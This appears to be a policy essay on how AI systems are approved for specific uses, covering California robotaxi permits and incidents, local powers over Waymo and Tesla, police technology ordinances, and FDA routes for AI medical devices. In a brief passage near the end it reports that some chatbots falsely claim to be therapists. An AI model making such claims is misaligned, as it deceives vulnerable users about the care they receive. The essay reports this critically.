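The last gap is the longest at 266 days, and the CPUC accounts for 184 of them. Waymo took 68 days to file its revised plan. CPUC staff worked on it for 93 days before asking for more information on 1 May. Waymo answered in 14 days, and approval followed 91 days later. Throughout the gap, the DMV's permit allowed Waymo's cars to drive in the new areas, but Waymo could not sell driverless rides there.

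The extra time gave the public Waymo's answers to two staff questions, about how it would stop children from riding alone and how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its age checks when people open accounts, its methods of detecting unaccompanied minors in the car, and its emergency staff and procedures. The revised plan also covered new features, such as a screen prompt for passengers who need urgent help. Staff judged the answers sufficient and approved the expansion as requested. The letter does not mention any changes Waymo had to make to the service as a condition of approval.

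These are real risks, and the DMV's review is not designed to look for them. It is less clear why checking them took half a year, when two earlier reviews of the same company's plan took 42 and 54 days from filing. The expansion was larger and included a new vehicle, which explains some of the difference. If the two agencies had reviewed the application at the same time, the passenger questions need not have delayed the service for so long.

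San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System also protested that stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys, citing a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. The CPUC replied that safe operation on the road was the DMV's responsibility, but the DMV had approved the expansion a month before the power failure. CPUC staff did ask Waymo about disruptions in May, so the event had some effect on the CPUC's review. But the transit agency had no formal way to make either agency rule on its objection before the service was approved.

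A company does not have to start service at once in every area its approval covers. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that Waymo said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego.

### The suspension of Cruise

On the day of Waymo's first approval, the commissioners also allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to expand its paid service in San Francisco. Six days later, city agencies asked the commission to suspend both approvals. The next day a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

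On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software misjudged the type of collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

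The approval process did not catch the fault, and it is hard to see how it could have. The sequence of events was so rare that a company could drive its test miles many times over without encountering it. A safety case might have covered what a car should do when a person may be underneath it, but only if somebody had thought to ask. The current rules include "exacerbating injury" among the risks the DMV considers, which is what the Cruise car did.

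Suspension contained the failure, but it took 22 days, partly because of a dispute over what Cruise had told officials. The DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when they first met. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection and had not described the dragging themselves. A regulator that depends on a company's own data will act more slowly when the company is not candid. The 2026 rules let the DMV demand camera footage and sensor data after a crash, and misrepresenting safety information is grounds for immediate suspension.

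The effects went beyond California. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide within days, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024. In February 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission still listed Cruise's 2023 expansion as on hold.

### The power failure of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped in intersections and held up traffic, and the company paused its service. Waymo said its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the responses were delayed. Waymo said its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

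Testing individual cars would not easily reveal this weakness, because a single car that waits a few seconds for advice causes no trouble. The problem arose when hundreds of cars needed help from the same staff at once, so its size depended on the number of cars, the number of staff and how much of the city was dark. An ODD that lists roads, hours and weather may not mention any of these factors. Two companies with identical cars could pass the same test and perform very differently in a blackout.

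The 2026 rules deal with such events mainly while they are happening. Local emergency officials can electronically send a company a geofence, which marks an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes, though a car stuck in traffic may take longer to get out. From 1 July 2026 companies must also certify that they answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Meeting that limit depends on having enough staff, which was the difficulty in December.

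### The crash record and the freeway restriction

By the time of the power failure, there was good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Serious crashes are rare, so the second figure is less certain. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. Waymo took part in both studies, but they used different records, and both found large differences from human drivers.

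These results are far stronger evidence than 50,000 test miles, and they were possible only because California and other places let the service start small and grow. But crash rates do not count cars that block a fire engine or stop in a dark intersection, so the events of 20 December would barely affect them. The results also come almost entirely from city streets, because Waymo did not open freeway rides to the public until November 2025.

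A year later, on 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A video had also shown one of the cars trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic on a freeway. The department called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard". MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction applies to both driverless testing and the commercial service.

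The DMV could do this because the 2026 rules allow it to restrict part of a permit. It can limit the fleet size, area, road types or hours, or require a person in the car. Normally it must give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard. The company may then ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, where their record was strong, whereas Cruise had lost its whole driverless service.

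The order had no force outside California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The same software drives the cars in all of these places, so a fault found in one state is probably present in the others. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the California restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. To have it lifted, Waymo must give the DMV data showing how it corrected them. The likely remedy is a software update, which Waymo can install without an amended permit.

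## What a city can approve or refuse

No city had a vote on any of these California decisions. San Francisco could not have refused Waymo its first permit or kept the company's cars off the city's freeways. In much of the United States, cities have no power to approve robotaxis, though people often talk as if they do.

### Who may issue a permit

NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from the National Association of City Transportation Officials, describes three common situations. Florida, Texas and some other states forbid cities to regulate any part of robotaxi testing or service. In California, the state runs the permit system and cities only receive notice. In states such as Washington and Illinois, the law is unsettled, and NACTO expects cities to end up with some authority. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* reports that bills on automated vehicles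 have failed in Washington, Illinois, Oregon, Minnesota and Virginia.

A city without permit power still has its ordinary powers over streets and buildings. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV. Cities also decide where a company may park and charge its fleet, and NACTO suggests using that decision to bargain for data. In late 2025, Santa Monica simply told Waymo to stop charging cars overnight at two depots after neighbours complained about the beeping, and the dispute went to court. These powers can make a company more cooperative, but they don't let a city review whether the cars are safe enough to start service.

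Most cities also know very little about the robotaxis on their streets. NACTO warns that companies are unlikely to share trip numbers or incident records unless a permit requires it, so it advises staff to collect complaints from city hotlines and count the cars in existing video footage. Cities usually take staff from other projects to do this, because robotaxi companies rarely pay a fee that would fund new positions.

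### What California told San Francisco and San Diego

Before paid driverless rides existed, San Francisco proposed to the CPUC, which was then writing its rules, that companies first run limited pilots with local authorities. The commission rejected this in 2020, saying it would produce a "patchwork of local regulations" and give cities "veto power" over the terms of any service. Waymo (2026) later quoted those words in its reply to San Diego.

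San Francisco applied for a rehearing after the commissioners approved Waymo's first paid driverless service in August 2023. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, and two other city bodies objected that the approval set no limit on the area, the hours or the number of cars, and didn't require Waymo to report the many times its cars had got in the way on the street. They also argued that the commission had used too informal a procedure for such a large decision. The commission amended its resolution that November but kept the approval. San Francisco went to court in December and lost in 2025. Even if the city had won, the court could only have sent the decision back to the commission, not given it to the city.

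Other local governments also objected without success. When Waymo applied in 2024 to expand to Los Angeles and further down the Peninsula, the Los Angeles transport department, San Mateo County and the city of South San Francisco all protested. CPUC (2024) records their protests and 81 supportive responses, and approves the expansion. The commissioners upheld this staff decision that June.

San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which also regulates taxis, protested the expansion Waymo filed in January 2026. Besides raising its concern about blocked tracks, MTS argued that Waymo would damage the taxi trade and that cities and counties should decide whether a driverless service can operate there. Its taxi advisory committee filed a second protest, asking the commission to refuse the expansion because drivers would lose their jobs.

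Huneycutt rejected both protests without weighing their arguments. The commission's procedure accepts a protest on six grounds, such as poor notice, a material error in the data, or a conflict with a statute or an earlier order. Staff treated the arguments about taxis and local control as objections to settled policy and pointed MTS to an open rulemaking on automated vehicles. The commission was right under its own rules, because MTS had not disputed Waymo's passenger safety plan. No local agency outside San Diego objected to the expansion, which ran from Sacramento to Chula Vista.

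A month after the approval, San Diego's city council unanimously asked state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). By November a video was circulating of a Waymo car stuck on the trolley tracks (Hatlestad, *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, 2026). MTS had described this kind of event in its protest, though one stuck car is little evidence of how often it will happen. Local transport officials renewed their call for more control that month, after an incident at a trolley station and the state's freeway ban (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

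The commission's worry about a patchwork is reasonable. Waymo's new territory includes Oakland, Berkeley, Alameda and Walnut Creek, and a passenger can cross several cities in one ride. If each city could refuse, the service might be split into disconnected areas. A weaker right would avoid this. The state could keep the decision but be required to answer in writing when a transit agency asks about a specific danger, such as what a car does when it loses its way at a rail crossing.

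### San Francisco's airport

San Francisco lost in court, but it does have control over robotaxis at San Francisco International Airport because it owns the airport. A company needs the airport's permission to pick up passengers there, regardless of its state permits.

In September 2025 the airport gave Waymo a three-phase pilot permit. Waymo would first test with a specialist behind the wheel, then carry employees, and finally carry the public. In January 2026 it began serving some public riders at the airport's rental car centre, a short train ride from the terminals. San Francisco had wanted a similar limited pilot for its streets in 2020. The airport got one by acting as a landlord, and it also chose where the cars would stop, which matters at a crowded terminal. It has this leverage only on its own roads.

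### New York's eight cars

New York City issues its own robotaxi permit, but only for testing. State law requires each test car to carry a person who is ready to take control. A company must first get a state permit, then apply to the city's Department of Transportation, which charges $5,000 a year, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*. The department reviews the test plan, the operators' training and the company's record in other cities. Carrying paying passengers also requires a licence from the Taxi and Limousine Commission.

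In August 2025, under Mayor Eric Adams, the city let Waymo test eight cars in Manhattan south of 112th Street and in part of Brooklyn. The city supervised the test closely for such a small fleet. Waymo submitted 10 reports and met the department more than 20 times, according to *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions.

Waymo's city and state permits both expired on 31 March 2026. THE CITY's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026) quotes a department spokesperson as saying that public safety came first and that policy under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, would "center workers and their well-being". The transport workers' union TWU, which had pressed the city to end the testing, told its members that the department had declined to renew. Waymo said it was waiting for the state permit. These accounts can all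 be true, because a permit with an end date lapses unless the regulator renews it. The city could end the testing without publishing a refusal or finding anything wrong with the cars.

Renewal would not have led to driverless rides, because the state still requires a person at the wheel. In February, Governor Kathy Hochul dropped a proposal to let companies offer driverless service outside New York City. Waymo can still drive its cars in the city by hand to collect data.

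In September, New Yorkers began to see Tesla's Cybercabs in Manhattan and Brooklyn. Tesla had not told the Department of Transportation, which contacted the company after its officials spotted the cars. The department concluded that Tesla needed no permit because its system is "Level 2" driver assistance, which a person must watch at all times, whereas Waymo's "Level 4" system can do all of the driving. A pedestrian would struggle to see the difference, since there is somebody in the driver's seat either way. The city gave the more capable system closer scrutiny and had no say over the one whose safety depends on a human staying alert. Such gaps are hard to avoid when a permit depends on a technical category, and a company can stay outside that category by claiming less for its system.

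### Minneapolis, Portland and Washington

The Minneapolis council tried to set a condition on robotaxis before any service had opened there. On 1 October 2026 it passed an ordinance requiring a human safety monitor in every driverless rideshare vehicle from October 2027. The monitor would need a driving licence and would earn at least the minimum wage. Waymo had been test-driving in the city since the previous winter, with people at the wheel and no customers.

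Jobs were a main reason for the ordinance. Council member Robin Wonsley said that automation had a record of displacing workers, and supporters feared that thousands of rideshare drivers would lose their income, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Supporters also raised safety concerns and wanted time to study the technology. Mayor Jacob Frey's office called the ordinance "a back door ban" and "bait" for the state to preempt the city, and Frey vetoed it. On 15 October, seven council members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine required, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Wonsley said supporters would try again.

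Frey's description seems fair. A company that must pay someone to sit in every car loses most of the savings from removing the driver. The rule is a crude safety measure because its reported terms give a company with a good record no way to earn an exemption. It is better suited to protecting jobs, which several of its backers openly wanted. The city may also have lacked the power to pass it. State legislators agreed in the spring that Minnesota needed a statewide law but could not agree on what it should contain, so it is unclear what cities may do. In neighboring St. Paul, the council has asked its planning commission to study the subject and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection.

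Oregon's bill failed, and Portland has been working on its own ordinance for robotaxis already testing on its streets. New Orleans has been doing the same. Neither city had finished its rules when Axios surveyed the field.

The Washington, D.C., council has been considering a bill that would cap the number of robotaxis and charge operators 15 cents a mile, or $30 for a car that drives 200 miles in a day. The charge is meant to keep empty cars from circling in search of riders. The Teamsters, a union that represents professional drivers, oppose the bill because they think it would open the city to robotaxis. The council also does the work of a state legislature, so no state can overrule it, although Congress can.

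The D.C. bill would give the city a job it is equipped to do. Officials can set a cap or a mileage charge without judging driving software. They need to understand traffic, and they can raise or lower the figure as they learn. A state safety review would also miss the problem they are dealing with, because a fleet could have an excellent crash record and still fill the streets with empty cars.

### Police technology, approved one use at a time

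Cities have much more say over what their own departments buy. Under a surveillance-technology ordinance, the police must get the council's approval before they acquire or use tools such as licence plate readers or drones. With each request, they submit a written policy covering the tool's purpose, who may see the data and how long the police will keep it. The American Civil Liberties Union has promoted such ordinances since 2016. Seattle strengthened an earlier law in 2017, Oakland passed an ordinance in 2018 and San Diego passed one in 2022.

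This is a clear case of approval by setting, because the council approves one technology for stated uses by one department. If the police later want to use traffic cameras to investigate burglaries, they have to ask the council again. The department that wants the tool usually writes the impact report that the council uses as evidence, and a panel of residents comments on the report before the council votes.

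San Diego underestimated how much work approval takes. Its ordinance covered equipment that departments already used as well as new purchases, and gave the city a year to review hundreds of items. As the deadline approached in 2023, the city had reviewed only a few, and departments faced having to switch off tools they relied on. The council extended the deadline and later narrowed the ordinance so that fewer routine tools needed a vote. Seattle took several years to review the roughly thirty existing technologies it started with. A city that requires approval for everything already in use starts with a backlog, and its council has limited meeting time to clear it.

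Refusals seem rare. In 2023 San Diego's privacy advisory board opposed a plan to put cameras and licence plate readers on several hundred streetlights. The council approved it and voted in December 2025 to keep the system. Oakland's council approved a new contract for plate-reading cameras that same month without the backing of its privacy commission. Seattle's council approved a network of police cameras in 2024 over the objections of its own advisory group. The firmest refusals have been bans on a whole category of technology, such as Oakland's 2019 ban on city use of facial recognition.

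A low refusal rate can mean that a council approves whatever the police request. It can also mean that departments drop or rewrite their weakest proposals before anybody votes. Both probably happen, and the voting record doesn't show how often each does. The ordinances do at least produce a public policy for each tool that residents and reporters can hold the police to.

Lack of expertise is a more serious weakness. In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance and found notable cases in which city employees did not recognise that a technology under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. A council is unlikely to ask how often a system misreads number plates if the people presenting it don't realise that it makes predictions.

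### School buses in Austin

Texas forbids Austin to regulate robotaxis, so no local body had approved Waymo's service there. But the city's school district documented one of the most serious faults in Waymo's software. The district's buses have cameras, installed to catch human drivers, that record any car passing while the bus's stop sign is out and children may be crossing. From the start of the school year in August 2025, the cameras also recorded Waymo vehicles doing this.

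By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations, at least five of which happened after Waymo told the district it had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses, and Waymo declined.

NHTSA already knew of the danger and had opened an investigation in October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. The video showed only one event, but Austin's cameras provided a count for one city over one autumn and showed that the first repair had not worked. In December Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA covering more than 3,000 vehicles nationwide and carried it out by updating their software.

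The violations continued, and the count in Austin had passed 20 by January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opened its own inquiry. In one case that month, according to the board's preliminary report, the car prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active, and the worker wrongly answered no. A software update could not have fixed the worker's error.

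The school district could detect the fault with its bus cameras but could not stop the cars. NHTSA had no cameras on the buses but could order a recall. A ban in Austin alone would have protected Austin's children and left the same software running in Atlanta and Phoenix. This is a strong argument for a national remedy. It is an equally strong argument for making sure that local reports reach the people who can act on them, because the district needed no knowledge of AI to notice a car driving past a bus.

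### Expertise, incumbents and consent

Judging whether a fleet is safe overall is much harder than spotting one kind of violation. In July 2026 a transport research team at New York's Hunter College, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. Waymo pointed out serious flaws in the analysis, and the team retracted it. The revised version found 62 percent fewer injury crashes for Waymo and 87 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (Nessen 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). If specialists can get the direction of the effect wrong, a council committee with a few part-time staff will not reliably do better.

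The episode also shows how much critics depend on the company for data. Schwartz had complained in April that robotaxi firms were "opaque with their data", and Waymo declined to give THE CITY any findings from its months of testing in New York. A city permit that required companies to share such data would help, even if the city left the analysis to someone else.

The other common complaint is that local approval protects incumbents. MTS regulates the taxis whose trade it was defending, and New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses close to 180,000 drivers. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) blames the taxi lobby for keeping the company out. But Waymo has lobbied too, and by September 2025 it had spent more than $3 million on lobbying city and state leaders in New York. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that the two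 companies together spent over $15 million lobbying the state in the first half of 2026, although $12.7 million of that came from an Uber-backed group campaigning mainly on insurance. Uber has its own interest, since it wants laws that require networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers.

Drivers are residents and voters, so a city that sides with them has not necessarily been captured by an interest group. Whether a city may refuse a safer car to protect jobs is a political question, and an elected council has a better claim to answer it than the staff of a state utilities commission. A council creates a problem when it makes that choice through a safety rule, because a company cannot use its crash record to answer an objection about jobs, and the public cannot judge a trade-off that nobody has stated.

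Some people who would benefit from the service are easy to overlook in a local dispute. The National Federation of the Blind's California affiliate and Mothers Against Drunk Driving both backed Waymo's 2026 expansion. They were heard in San Diego because Waymo had gathered letters from 111 organisations. A smaller company with a useful product might not have managed that, leaving its potential riders with nobody to speak for them at the hearing.

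## How medical devices are approved for a stated use

A company applies to one national agency, the FDA, for permission to sell a medical device anywhere in the United States, rather than applying to each city. The permission covers only the use that the company named. A system that detects diabetic eye disease may be sold in every state without having permission to look for glaucoma in the same photograph.

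The FDA distinguishes a device's intended use from its indications for use. The intended use is the general purpose, such as flagging urgent scans so that a radiologist reads them first. The indications are the condition, the patients and the circumstances the device is meant for. Two products can therefore share an intended use but cover different diseases.

### Three routes to the market

The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no application. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most AI that reads medical images, and Class III covers devices such as pacemakers, whose failure could kill. The approval route depends on the device's class and on whether a similar device is already on the market.

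Most companies take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The company picks a legally marketed device, called the predicate, and shows that its device is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The company often needs no trial with patients. For AI that reads scans, it can run the software on stored scans and compare the results with the judgement of expert radiologists. The route's weakness is that a device late in a long chain of comparisons can differ greatly from the first, because each device has to resemble only the predicate its maker chose.

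If a device has no suitable predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the company can file a De Novo request. It must show that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks, which usually requires clinical data for a diagnostic device. When the FDA grants the request, it sets "special controls", which are requirements for every later device of that type. Competitors can then use the first device as their predicate and take the 510(k) route.

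Premarket approval, for Class III devices, is the most demanding route. The company has no predicate to rely on and must provide reasonable assurance, normally through clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

The FDA "clears" a 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" only a premarket approval application, but all three decisions count as prior approval.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive. About three quarters of the entries are in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 devices listed in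 July 2025 had come through the 510(k) route.

### An eye test for people with diabetes

IDx-DR, one of those 52, screens patients for diabetic retinopathy in primary care clinics. The disease damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause vision loss before people notice any symptoms. A staff member photographs both eyes, and software on a remote server reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. No doctor has to interpret the pictures. IDx, the Iowa company that built the system, filed its De Novo request on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it on 11 April.

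The FDA's decision summary, available through Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes the trial behind that decision. At 10 primary care sites, IDx enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no symptoms or earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. For part of the enrolment, IDx sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to include enough serious cases. The staff who took the pictures had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training.

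At the same visit, a professional photographer took wider and more detailed images with a different camera. Three expert readers graded these without knowing the software's result, with the majority deciding the grade. The trial compared the software's results with the readers' grades for the 819 people who had a usable result from both.

The software found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent. It gave a correct negative result for 556 of the 621 people without it, a specificity of 89.5 percent. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85 and 82.5 percent that IDx had set in advance. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.9 to 92.9 percent, so the true figure could be a little below the target. In the summary's worst case, which assumes that everyone whose reference images were missing had the disease, sensitivity falls to 80.7 percent.

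The software caught every patient above a certain grade of severity, so most of the 25 people it missed had milder disease. But it missed three of the 19 people in whom a more sensitive scan showed sight-threatening swelling at the centre of the retina. The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases partly because the disease progresses slowly and patients should be screened again. A false alarm sends a patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see every year anyway.

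The authorisation then fixed the conditions of use closely to match the trial.

| What the label fixes | Limit for IDx-DR | Matching evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | More than mild diabetic retinopathy, and no other disease | Comparison with expert readers |
| Patients | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | 900 such patients, aged 22 and over |
| Operator and clinic | Trained staff in primary care clinics, on a physician's order | Novices with four hours of training at 10 sites |
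| Equipment | The Topcon NW400 camera | The same model of camera |

The limit on patients keeps out unusual cases, and it also keeps the system from being used on healthier groups, where more of its positive results would be wrong. In the trial, about a quarter of the participants had the disease, and 73 percent of positive results were correct. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has it, fewer than half of the positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

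The special controls require every later device of this type to come with clinical data, a training programme, and warnings against screening for other diseases. Several rivals have followed. AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in November 2022 after a trial with 531 subjects, has the same indication and camera as the first device, according to Innolitics. The FDA's form for another system, EyeArt, also covers severe, sight-threatening retinopathy and lists two Canon cameras in addition to the Topcon. Although these companies sell much the same service, the approved uses and cameras can differ from one label to the next.

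### One model and fifteen conditions

Getting permission for each stated use becomes laborious when a company wants to detect dozens of conditions. Aidoc, an Israeli company, sells software that flags urgent findings on CT scans. It has obtained 34 clearances since 2018, according to *K252970 BriefCase-Triage*, a page built from FDA records. One covers only aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery.

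Aidoc has since moved its products onto a foundation model, a large model trained on varied data that developers can adapt to many tasks. On 7 January 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a device built this way for 11 conditions at once, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture. The review took 112 days and used the aortic dissection product as the predicate. An aortic dissection is a torn artery and has little in common with a broken pelvis, but both products are intended to alert specialists to urgent scans, and the FDA accepted the comparison.

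Aidoc says it could include 11 conditions in one submission because it had a "breakthrough" designation, which the FDA gives to some promising devices for serious conditions. The American Hospital Association has complained that the 510(k) route "caps the number of indications" a company can seek at a time, as 24x7 reported. If there is a cap, it allows at least 11 conditions for a company with that designation.

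The clearance did not cover other conditions the foundation model could learn to find. When Aidoc wanted to add a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a fractured or dislocated shoulder, it filed again, and the FDA cleared a second device in early 2026. Aidoc tested the device for each condition on 280 scans from six American sites, with three senior radiologists deciding what each scan showed. Sensitivity ranged from 94.8 to 97.8 percent and specificity from 95.9 to 99.3 percent. Because some scans served for more than one condition, Aidoc needed only 772 different scans instead of 1,120. A family of related conditions therefore takes fewer scans to test than the same number of unrelated products.

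Testing each condition separately can hide the overall rate of false alarms, though, because a radiologist receives flags for every condition. If the errors were independent, a scan showing none of the four conditions would still get at least one false flag about 11 percent of the time. With eleven conditions at 97 percent specificity each, that would rise to about 28 percent. Real errors probably overlap, so the true figures may be lower. The published summary omits the combined rate, which will matter more to a hospital buying the software than any of the separate rates.

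The claims for both devices are modest. Neither device removes a scan from the normal queue or moves it back, and their preview images carry a notice that they are not for diagnosis. Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage*, a consultancy's study of a similar product, predicts that many foundation-model developers will start with guarded triage claims like these and expand cautiously. The FDA expects more evidence for diagnostic claims than for triage claims because a wrong diagnosis may lead to the wrong treatment, while a wrong flag wastes a few minutes.

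### Changes after clearance

A company must file a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company decides for itself whether a change requires a new filing, records its reasons, and may have to defend them to an inspector. A fix that only restores the software to its cleared specification usually does not require one.

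IDx-DR shows which changes to an authorised device need a new submission in practice. The 2018 authorisation included a protocol describing how large a change in the algorithm's performance would trigger one. In 2021 the company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, obtained a 510(k) for a new user workflow, with a usability study showing that untrained operators could still take good pictures. In 2022 it needed another for version 2.3 of the software. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that the company ran the old and new versions on the images of 850 people from the original trial. Sensitivity went from 87.37 to 87.69 percent and specificity from 89.53 to 90.07 percent, while the share of patients who got a usable result fell slightly. The change was small for a federal review, but nobody outside the company would have known that without the comparison.

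A predetermined change control plan lets a company avoid some of these repeat submissions. A law Congress passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to review planned changes together with the device. In the plan, the company first describes each modification it expects to make, such as retraining the algorithm on images from a new make of scanner. It then explains its method, including the data it will use, the tests it will run, the results the new version must achieve and how it will tell users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If an update passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without another submission. If the update fails, or falls outside the plan and could significantly affect safety, the company needs a new submission.

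The plan must keep the device within its intended use, so a company cannot use it to turn an eye test into a heart test. The plan suits improvements that a company can foresee and measure. Unlike California's list for robotaxis, which covers changes that need permission, an FDA plan lists changes that no longer need it.

These plans predate the law. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first to 2020. Many devices still have none, including Aidoc's device for 11 conditions.

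### Uses outside the label

The FDA regulates what companies sell, and Congress has told it not to interfere with the practice of medicine. A doctor does not need anyone's permission to use a legally marketed device on a patient or for a condition that the label does not mention. This is called off-label use, and the company may not promote it.

For AI, this weakens the link between the evidence and the actual use. A clinic could photograph the eyes of a patient already diagnosed with retinopathy, although the trial excluded such people. Many of the limits on a medical label are only instructions, whereas a California robotaxi's software keeps the car within the limits of its permit. Doctors are restrained mainly by their own judgement, the fear of a lawsuit, and insurers who may refuse to pay. Some designers build limits into the product. IDx-DR, for example, rejects pictures that are too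 poor to read, but it cannot tell whether the patient has seen an eye specialist before.

At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, some panel members questioned whether the agency should help decide who is accountable for generative AI, which creates new text or images, because the FDA does not regulate medical practice. One panellist, Peter Elkin, said local governance was probably more important than national rules because values are often local, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Hospitals would be the obvious place for local governance, especially because the same software can perform differently from one hospital to another.

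### Medical software that is not a device

The FDA regulates only a subset of the AI used in health care, as Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) points out. Since 2016 the law has excluded some software that helps professionals make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
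3. It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

IDx-DR fails the first condition because it analyzes photographs. Software that suggests drugs by matching a patient's record to published guidelines may meet all four.

The FDA loosened its reading of the third condition on 6 January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define that phrase. The definition matters because a doctor who sees one answer has less reason to question it than a doctor who sees three. A company may also rely on its own software to decide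 that only one option is appropriate.

On the same day, the FDA revised its policy on wellness products, such as fitness trackers. Products that measure blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen levels can now avoid oversight if they meet certain criteria, according to the National Law Review. The FDA issued both documents without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called unusual for changes of this size.

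General-purpose chatbots fall outside FDA oversight for a different reason. The exclusion for decision support covers software for professionals, not chatbots that advise patients. But a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which the FDA judges largely from the maker's claims. Companies present ChatGPT and Claude as general assistants. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA does not currently oversee such commercial chatbots, although people ask them about symptoms, medicines and mental health. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models had used one for mental health. He added that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

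A company that sold the same model as a treatment for depression would have to deal with the FDA, so patients may get the most careful product from the company that makes the boldest claim. Like Tesla in New York, a software company can avoid scrutiny by claiming less for its product. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by helping with administration.

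### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

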